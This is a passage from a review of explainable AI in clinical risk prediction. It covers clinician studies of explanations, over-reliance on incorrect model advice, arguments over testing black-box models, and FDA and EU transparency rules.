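Many studies measure only opinions of the explanations. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 12 cardiologists read reports based on SHAP values for normal and abnormal heartbeats. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid, but they did not diagnose anyone as part of the survey. Studies often don't collect even opinions. *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics* (Eshkiki,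 Tanhaei and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43 papers, of which only 44% proposed any validation centred on people.

Clinicians' opinions are still useful for designing a display. The review *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* reports that hospital staff prefer risks as whole-number percentages and find decimals, negative values and totals other than 100% confusing. Raw SHAP values often have all three.

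People may prefer one explanation method over another partly because of how it is displayed. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students reported understanding and trusting Occlusion-1, a simpler attribution method, more than SHAP. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for format, which suggests that people mainly liked explanations written as text.

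### What nurses and doctors valued

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of explanation of the same model. The model, an LSTM trained on 284,302 hospital admissions, estimates the risk that a patient on a general ward will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Thirty-nine nurses and doctors recruited from hospitals in Wisconsin and Chicago completed the survey.

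The researchers started from five real cases in the top 5% of predicted risk and altered some values to raise the risk further. For each case, participants saw these explanations in random order:

- An attribution, computed with integrated gradients, scored the measurements that most affected the prediction.
- A counterfactual showed a small set of changes that would take the patient out of the top 5%. In one example, these were a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less supplied oxygen and higher blood pressure.
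- A rule listed conditions that would probably keep the patient in the top 5% whatever the other values were. In the same example, one condition was supplied oxygen above 21%.

Air is about 21% oxygen, so that condition means only that the patient was receiving extra oxygen. The counterfactual describes the model and is not treatment advice, since turning down the oxygen could harm the patient.

Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "this explanation increased my trust" on a scale from −2 to 2. They also ranked the five measurements that best showed the patient was at risk, and could change the ranking after each explanation. The averages were:

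| Measure | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust in the model | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Explanation was understandable | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Changes to the top-five ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions did best on every measure, but not by much. After adjustment for differences between cases and participants, their lead in the ratings was about 0.2 points. When Brown and colleagues asked about each type of explanation in general at the end of the survey, the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant.

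The ranking task may also have favoured attributions. An attribution display is already a list of scored measurements, and it contained 5.6 of them on average, compared with 3.8 for each of the other explanation types. Participants shown attributions therefore had more suggestions to copy into their own lists.

Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted to see several types of explanation together, and seven of those wanted all three. Thirty preferred a short attribution that showed only the most important measurements. Doctors considered explanations more important after using them, but nurses' opinions did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow fixed protocols more often, so an explanation is less likely to affect what they do.

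The study did not test whether anyone made better decisions. There was no correct ranking to show whether a changed ranking was an improvement. All five patients were also meant to be at high risk, so participants had no false alarm to catch. Brown and colleagues write that explanations can improve decisions by offering a second opinion, but warn that explanations of incorrect predictions have led to worse decisions in earlier studies.

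### When following advice helps

Suppose a doctor and a risk model separately judge whether each of 100 patients has a disease. Both are right about 65 patients and both are wrong about 10. Only the model is right about another 15, and only the doctor is right about the last 10. In total, the doctor is right about 75 patients and the model about 80.

What happens when they work together depends on how often the doctor accepts the model's advice in those 25 disagreements:

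| Advice the doctor accepts | Errors corrected | Errors added | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 40%, whether right or wrong | 6 | 4 | 77 |
| 80%, whether right or wrong | 12 | 8 | 79 |
| 80% when right, 20% when wrong | 12 | 2 | 85 |

An explanation that raises acceptance from 40% to 80% would improve accuracy by two points here, even if it didn't help the doctor recognise bad advice. If the model were right in only 10 of the disagreements and the doctor in 15, the same explanation would lower accuracy by two points. The doctor and model together do better than either alone only in the last row, where the doctor can tell when the model is wrong.

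Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong. In a thesis on predicting whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed, Orlowska found signs of over-reliance among clinicians. They saw explanations based on SHAP or on a small decision tree, and they followed 86% of the predictions although only half were correct. If both figures cover the same cases, the clinicians must have followed at least 36 of every 50 incorrect predictions. They rated SHAP as more understandable and helpful than the decision tree, but this did not prevent over-reliance.

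A study can't detect over-reliance if all its advice is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations improved accuracy, but the researchers tested only correct advice, so anything that made participants follow the advice more often would have improved their scores. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and recommend testing different kinds of error.

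### Antidepressants and incorrect recommendations

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation, eight with a correct one and four with a deliberately incorrect one. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves but presented them as the output of machine-learning models.

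Five specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as the best choice (1 point), a fair choice (0.5) or the worst choice (0). The clinicians averaged 0.357 without recommendations and 0.356 with them. They would have averaged 0.667 if they had always followed the recommendations.

Correct recommendations raised the score by 0.027, which could be due to chance, and incorrect ones lowered it by 0.058. There were twice as many correct recommendations, so the effects cancelled out and the average score did not improve. If the same effects held for a system that was wrong one time in ten, the clinicians' average score would rise by about 0.02.

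Jacobs and colleagues also varied the explanation. The placebo said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. A feature-based explanation listed four facts from the patient's history, much as a short SHAP list would. The last type gave prescribing rules of thumb, such as choosing a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. These were the average scores:

| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Incorrect recommendation |
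|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

None of the explanations significantly improved decisions when the recommendation was correct. When it was incorrect, clinicians who saw facts from the patient's history as the explanation did significantly worse than they had without any recommendation. The study is good evidence that wrong advice makes decisions worse and that explanations don't reliably prevent this. It is weaker evidence that listing facts adds to the harm, because scores for incorrect recommendations did not differ significantly between explanations.

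The clinicians did not notice their decisions getting worse. Their confidence was about 3.6 out of 5 with incorrect recommendations and 3.7 without any. Their opinions of the system also poorly predicted how they used it. Those more familiar with machine learning rated the recommendations as more helpful, but those who called themselves extremely familiar chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not familiar at all. Clinicians with more familiarity were also slightly less accurate, so ignoring the advice was not a sign of better judgement.

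### Biased models of breathing failure

In Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues' *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure in nine written cases. Participants saw each patient's symptoms, test results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

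The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see the model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanations highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Some cases used a standard model, while others used one that the researchers had deliberately biased. Without a model, participants were right in 73% of their assessments. The models changed this as follows:

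| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.9 points higher | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased | 11.3 points lower | about 9 points lower |

With the standard model, the explanation added only 1.5 points to the benefit of the prediction. With the biased model, it recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost, but this recovery was not statistically significant.

These explanations should have been especially helpful because they showed what was wrong with the model. Michigan Engineering describes a patient who did not have pneumonia although the model predicted it. The explanation highlighted areas outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. In other cases, the model relied on signs of low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician can therefore accept a wrong prediction even when a faithful explanation reveals the error.

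To use such a warning, a clinician has to know that the highlighted area influenced the prediction, recognise that it is medically irrelevant and conclude that the prediction is unreliable. They might instead assume that the model has found something they can't see. A developer who looks at hundreds of highlighted X-rays is much more likely to notice that the same irrelevant area keeps being highlighted.

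### What the explanation adds to the prediction

Clinicians who make better decisions when shown a predicted risk and its explanation may have been helped only by the predicted risk. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that warns anaesthetists when a patient's blood oxygen is likely to fall. The system displays the risk and the factors that raise or lower it.

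Anaesthetists who reviewed data from past operations predicted low oxygen better with the system than without it. The researchers estimated that anaesthetists currently anticipate 15% of these events and would anticipate 30% with the system's help. According to the University of Washington, that could mean anticipating 2.4 million more cases a year in the United States. But the anaesthetists saw the risk and the reasons together, so the comparison does not show whether the reasons helped. The estimate also assumes that anaesthetists would perform as well in the operating theatre, where they have other things to watch, as they did on recorded data.

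Separating the effect of an explanation from the effect of the prediction requires a group, or a stage of the test, with the prediction alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study that did this with 35 neurosurgeons, who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map added. The first increase was statistically significant, but the second could be due to chance. The heat map also came last, so extra time with the scans might account for some of the second increase.

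This was one of only eight studies in the review (about 16%) with a low risk of bias. Another of the eight randomly assigned 118 people to different explanations and found that counterfactual images were better than LIME for trust, understanding and satisfaction. The participants were not medical experts, so the result is weak evidence about what would help a doctor.

Explanations may even reduce the benefit of a prediction. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that Orson Xu and colleagues tested a system for diagnosing skin disease on nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary-care doctors. Its explanations were heat maps or text written by a language model. The public's accuracy improved, but MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* attributes this largely to people deferring to the system. Members of the public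 believed the written explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing.

Doctors were better at resisting wrong advice, and they did best when they saw only the prediction. This is more encouraging than Jabbour and colleagues' result, where wrong predictions greatly reduced clinicians' accuracy. The difference may be due to the task, since a doctor can compare a suggested skin diagnosis directly with the photograph. The kinds of error the models made may also matter.

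People relied more on the system if they saw an explanation before forming their own opinion, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. Software could ask doctors for a provisional diagnosis before showing the prediction. This would take extra time, and doctors who had already committed to a wrong diagnosis might be slower to accept good advice, so this approach would need testing with both correct and incorrect predictions.

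### How a plausible explanation can hide an error

Doctors tend to judge an explanation by comparing it with what they already know. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study about heart disease, several clinicians approved of SHAP because its explanations agreed with their experience. One said of the top-ranked blood test, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance."

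This comparison can reveal an absurd reason, but it can't show that the predicted risk is correct. For the invented patient with all three findings, the risk table gives 26% and the logistic regression in the first section gives 36%. The explanations for both predictions could list the same three findings, so a doctor couldn't tell from them which number was wrong.

An explanation may also direct a doctor's attention to the evidence for a prediction and away from the evidence against it. A doctor who checks only the listed findings may confirm that they are all in the record and still miss an unlisted fact that should have changed the diagnosis.

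Clinicians don't necessarily pay more attention to an explanation when the advice is unsafe. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulation. The doctors examined six patients with sepsis, represented by a mannequin, and prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. They then saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation with several explanations and could change their prescription.

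The doctors looked at unsafe recommendations more than safe ones, so they seem to have noticed that something was wrong. But they did not spend noticeably more time on the explanations when the advice was unsafe. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were also had no clear relationship with how long they looked at them. With 19 doctors, the study could have missed a modest effect, but its results are another reason not to rely on usefulness ratings alone.

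Giving clinicians a false explanation can help show whether they use an explanation's content. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test for a model that recommends insulin doses. The researchers shuffled the model's reasons and their scores, then showed them to doctors without saying they were faulty. If doctors are as willing to follow advice with shuffled reasons as with real ones, the real reasons probably aren't informing their decisions. The researchers used only 10 cases, too few for a precise answer, but larger studies could use the same design.

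### A diabetes specialist reads REVEAL's reasons

In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined written explanations from REVEAL, a system that predicts type 2 diabetes from clinical notes. A language model writes ten predictions with reasons, a smaller model scores them, and a majority vote among the highest-scoring ones decides the final prediction.

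A senior endocrinologist assessed a small set of patients from their last two notes, then read REVEAL's explanations and reassessed them. The explanations never changed the specialist's judgement. The paper describes four of these cases:

| Patient | Specialist's risk | REVEAL's risk | Diabetes recorded later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity and a mother with diabetes | high | high | no |
| High blood pressure and cholesterol | high | high | yes |
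| Aged 40, high blood pressure, slightly raised glucose | low | high | no |
| Severe obesity, normal long-term blood sugar | high | low | yes |

In both disagreements, the specialist was right to ignore REVEAL. The explanation for the 40-year-old looked thorough, with six numbered reasons, but one cited a glucose result as evidence of high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. Others cited asthma, a cough and advice to stop a decongestant. The specialist noticed the triglyceride mistake and questioned the decongestant.

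For the severely obese patient, REVEAL discounted a body mass index of 55.7 because it was not much higher than before. It gave more weight to the normal blood sugar result and to the absence of other risk factors from the notes. The specialist thought that the patient's obesity and Hispanic ethnicity should have counted for more, though REVEAL's reasoning sounds balanced.

A doctor who agrees with a conclusion may also leave an error in the explanation unmentioned. For the patient whose mother had diabetes, REVEAL's explanation misclassified a body mass index of 33.4 as class 2 obesity, which normally starts at 35. The specialist didn't mention this in the published comment. The error probably made no difference here, since the specialist had already judged the risk to be high, but it shows that a doctor can agree with a conclusion without having checked the details of the explanation.

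Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest that the explanations are not unduly persuasive. This is only partly reassuring, because the study had one specialist, who had formed an opinion before seeing the explanations. A less experienced doctor who read them first might be easier to persuade. The explanations also did not improve any of the specialist's judgements, which is unsurprising given REVEAL's AUC of only 0.58 on this hospital's data. The same researchers' graph network, which does not write explanations, had an AUC of 0.72.

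### Which methods researchers have tested on clinicians

Most of the experiments with clinicians test attributions, shown as lists of measurements or as heat maps. Raw attention weights have been tested much less. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to use attention weights, but the task was to sort research articles by study design, not to assess patients.

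Each expert classified 200 articles. A transformer suggested a category and its probability, and the display marked the words in the abstract that had the highest attention weights. Some displays used a coloured background, some made important words darker and others drew a bar under each word. The experts also classified articles without any marking.

The experts rated the marked words poorly. The highest average reported for any display and article type was 2.58 out of 5, for coloured backgrounds on systematic reviews, while bars scored between 1.57 and 1.75. The predicted probability scored above 4 for every article type. The model had an F1 score of 0.97, so the experts may have needed little further evidence.

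Reported mental effort was lower with the coloured background (37 out of 100) than with plain text (46). But the experts felt that they performed best, and were least frustrated, without marked words. Carvallo and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the normal display might explain this. They do not report whether the marked words made the experts' classifications more accurate, so the study provides better evidence about the design of the display than about its effect on decisions.

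There is hardly any evidence of this kind for distillation. The decision tree in Orlowska's thesis comes close, because a doctor reads a simple model in place of a complex one, but clinicians found it took more effort to use than SHAP. The studies of student models described earlier measured accuracy or fidelity, and a specialist reviewed some of the resulting trees, but none of these studies tested whether clinicians made better decisions with a student model.

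Intrinsically interpretable models have a longer history in clinics, but that history doesn't test whether their readability helps doctors. The 2HELPS2B score predicted seizures well in new patients, but this doesn't show that doctors use it better because they can see how the points add up. Testing that would mean giving two groups of doctors the same predicted risks and showing only one group the calculation. Brown and colleagues' study doesn't provide that test for interpretable models either, because a separate method produced its rules to explain a neural network.

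There is even less evidence on whether explanations improve patients' health. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, reviewed research from 2018 to early 2026 and found a lack of prospective trials, although SHAP is now the main explanation method in their field. If an explanation improves accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, as in Jabbour and colleagues' standard cases, a trial would need roughly 12,000 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting an effect on deaths or complications would probably take many more, because most changes in a decision do not change what happens to the patient.

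## Can a tested risk tool be used without an explanation?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Both drugs stayed in use because they helped patients. In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London argued that hospitals should judge risk models the same way. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) summarises his reasons: medicine and deep learning both produce tools that work before anyone understands why, and causal explanations of a model's output are often misleading because the model has learned only associations. London therefore argues that models should be tested like other treatments, preferably in randomised trials, and that doctors can use a model that passes even though it is a black box.

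London adds that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this made cancer less likely to return, until trials showed the theory was wrong.

He also disputes the lesson usually drawn from the pneumonia model that linked asthma to a lower risk of death. He thinks the mistake would have been to use the model to decide whom to send home without testing it on that decision. This defence is fair, but it understates the value of being able to read the model. Reading the rule avoided the risk that such a test could have posed to patients with asthma.

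Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a similar position because of weaknesses in the explanations themselves. They doubt that current methods can provide trust, transparency or protection from bias when a doctor is deciding about one patient, and would rely on thorough testing instead. They still see a use for explanations, and *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

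A more faithful explanation method would weaken Ghassemi and colleagues' argument but not London's, which doesn't depend on how good explanations are. Both arguments rely on demanding tests that few models have passed, and a good AUC on old hospital records is not the kind of evidence London had in mind.

### What a test can miss

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanation against critics who doubt that the methods are reliable enough for guidelines and standards. Grote makes more specific objections to relying on tests alone.

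Trial results may carry over less well for models than for drugs, because a drug is the same in every hospital, while a model's inputs depend on local equipment, record-keeping and patients. Grote cites a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting made many of the photographs unusable.

This example is a stronger argument for local testing than for explanation. No account of how the model processes retinal images would have revealed the lighting in the clinic. Explanations are more useful for another of Grote's examples, a group of models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Many relied on text in the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. A heat map can expose such a fault before the model reaches a second hospital. A test at the second hospital might also expose the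 fault, but would not show its cause.

A hospital can, to some extent, check its own data for a shift. If it follows 100 patients of each type in the invented heart-failure table, it should expect 86 cases in total over a year, and chance alone would rarely take the count outside 69 to 103. A count of 120 would show that the model underestimates the risk there. The hospital would have to wait a year for this result, though, and it could still miss errors in a small group. Among eight patients with a rare condition, it might expect only one case, which is too few to show whether their predicted risks were wrong.

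Grote also objects that good average performance doesn't make a model reliable for every patient. This is true, but an explanation doesn't make it reliable for every patient either. Knowing what the model leaves out often helps a doctor more. Suppose a patient with a predicted risk of 26% has recently had chemotherapy that can damage the heart. The doctor can tell that 26% may be too low, because the model's three inputs don't include drugs. The doctor needs only a list of the inputs to see this, and SHAP values for them would add nothing.

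Another argument is that clinicians owe patients reasons. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* weighs explanation against four principles of medical ethics: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch expect doctors to have a professional obligation to follow AI systems that become more accurate than they are, although many will be black boxes. Grote shares the worry that patients could then lose their part in treatment decisions, and also worries that London's approach leaves the doctor with little to do but defer.

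Yet Grote does not think patients need an explanation of each output. He thinks they should learn how the model functions in general, from a doctor or a consent form. For example, a doctor could tell the invented patient that about 26 in 100 people with the same findings develop heart failure within a year, and how accurate such predictions have been locally. That is a reason for closer follow-up, and the doctor can give it without knowing how the model works internally.

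### Grote's conditions

Grote prefers models that are interpretable by design, but his defence of them is conditional. He distinguishes strong interpretability, as in regressions and decision trees, from moderate interpretability, where a deep network has some readable parts. He doubts that the strong kind can replace the best networks where these perform exceptionally well, so he mainly defends the moderate kind. His case depends on several things that researchers still have to show:

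- The model predicts about as well as an opaque one, or loses so little accuracy that steadier performance across hospitals makes up for it.
- Developers can control it better, and clinicians who use it make fewer errors than with existing explanation methods.
- Doctors understand the disease well enough to judge whether the model's reasons make sense.
- Training remains affordable when the model has to cover many diseases.

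Grote's main example is a network that predicts whether a breast lesion is malignant by comparing parts of a mammogram with typical cases. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions on some of the training images, and the training penalised the network for using irrelevant areas. Its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote calls this close, but the gap might matter to a patient. He also acknowledges that it is unclear how the network compares with an unrestricted one, so the example doesn't yet meet his first condition.

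That condition is easier to meet for tables of health-record data, where, as Rudin argues, readable models often predict about as well as black boxes. A hospital has good reason to choose a readable model over a black box that is equally accurate and has passed the same tests. The dispute is about cases where the readable model is worse or doesn't exist. In those cases, a hospital could reasonably use a well-tested black box, provided it tests the model on its own patients, keeps monitoring it and tells doctors what the inputs are.

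### The American test for software that is not a device

In the United States, an opaque risk tool can be legal. Its opacity mainly affects whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. A law of December 2016 excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
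2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as diagnoses and single test results.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it.

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, is dated 29 January 2026. It made a small correction to the 6 January version, which had revised the 2022 guidance. It is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in ways other than those it recommends.

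The FDA recommends that developers state the tool's purpose, its intended users and patients, and its inputs. They should also describe in plain language how they built the model, what data they used and how the model performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show relevant information, including any missing or unexpected values. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, advises developers that the more of a black box their software is, the greater the risk that the FDA will call it a device.

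If a decision is urgent, explaining the prediction does not keep software from counting as a device, because the FDA assumes that a clinician won't have time to review the basis for the prediction. This is one reason the FDA counts software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the revised guidance moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth but still did not define which decisions are time-critical.

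The FDA's examples show roughly which programs it regulates. One program predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it, provided that it meets the other criteria. If the same program predicted an event within the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it. The FDA would probably not regulate the invented heart-failure model, which predicts one-year risk from three inputs, if its developer supplied the recommended information.

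Another of the FDA's examples comes closest to requiring an explanation of each prediction. In it, a program uses the radiologist's report and other records to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases and disclosed a summary of its performance, but it fails the fourth criterion. The FDA gives three reasons: doctors can't tell which inputs the program uses, they lack details of the data, and they have no information about "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". Because the FDA considers these failings together, it isn't clear whether the last one alone would make the program fail.

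The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, not whether doctors actually check its recommendations. The experiments suggest that this difference matters, since some clinicians accepted wrong predictions even when the explanation showed what was wrong. Software that fails the criterion is still allowed if its developer meets the rules for devices. This requirement is closer to what London recommends than an exemption based on readability would be.

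### European duties and when they start

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, only a narrow group of AI medical devices may avoid this category, namely those whose makers can certify them without an outside assessor.

Article 13 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must cover matters such as its purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much and disregard its output. Neither article prescribes a method of explanation or specifies how faithfully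 an explanation must reflect the system's workings.

Article 86 goes further and gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. But it covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency triage of patients. It doesn't cover a system that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient whose doctor uses a one-year heart-failure model would probably have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

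The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way.

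How transparent a tool must be is still unsettled. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit duties under the Act where product laws already give equivalent protection.

The rules for medical devices could change again before 2028. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) notes that, unlike machinery, medical devices remain under both the AI Act and their own laws. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the device laws and amend the AI Act's list of product laws. The European Parliament is due to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's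 *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person, and Article 15 entitles that person to meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 22 normally doesn't cover a decision in which a doctor really weighs the predicted risk against other evidence. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. It is unsettled whether the same reasoning applies to a risk score that doctors almost always follow.

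### Which explanations could meet these duties

A short points score or additive model comes closest to what the FDA describes, because a doctor can follow how its logic applies to the patient. The developer would still have to describe the data and the testing. A regression with hundreds of terms might not qualify, since the FDA also wants developers to avoid overloading doctors with information. A program that analyses X-rays remains a device even if its logic is easy to follow, because the first criterion does not depend on readability.

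LIME and SHAP produce what looks like a list of key variables. Such a list might satisfy a regulator, but it doesn't let a doctor check how the model got from the variables to the risk. SHAP can also attribute part of a prediction to a test the patient never had, whereas the FDA wants the software to flag missing data. A developer who relies on SHAP would need to correct this and state the baseline.

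Raw attention weights are a weaker candidate, because they have no direction and may be unfaithful. RETAIN's contributions would be better.

With distillation, a regulator can treat a small student model like any other readable model if it replaces its teacher. If the hospital keeps using the teacher for predictions but shows the student's explanation, the doctor is reviewing the basis of a different model's prediction. This doesn't seem to fit the wording of the fourth criterion, but the FDA gives no example of such a pair.

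In Europe, a direct test of the model might do more than any of these. In another credit case in 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that people must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. It suggested that telling them how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. A hospital can do this for any model it can rerun. For the invented patient, it could report that the predicted risk would be 9% without atrial fibrillation instead of 26%.
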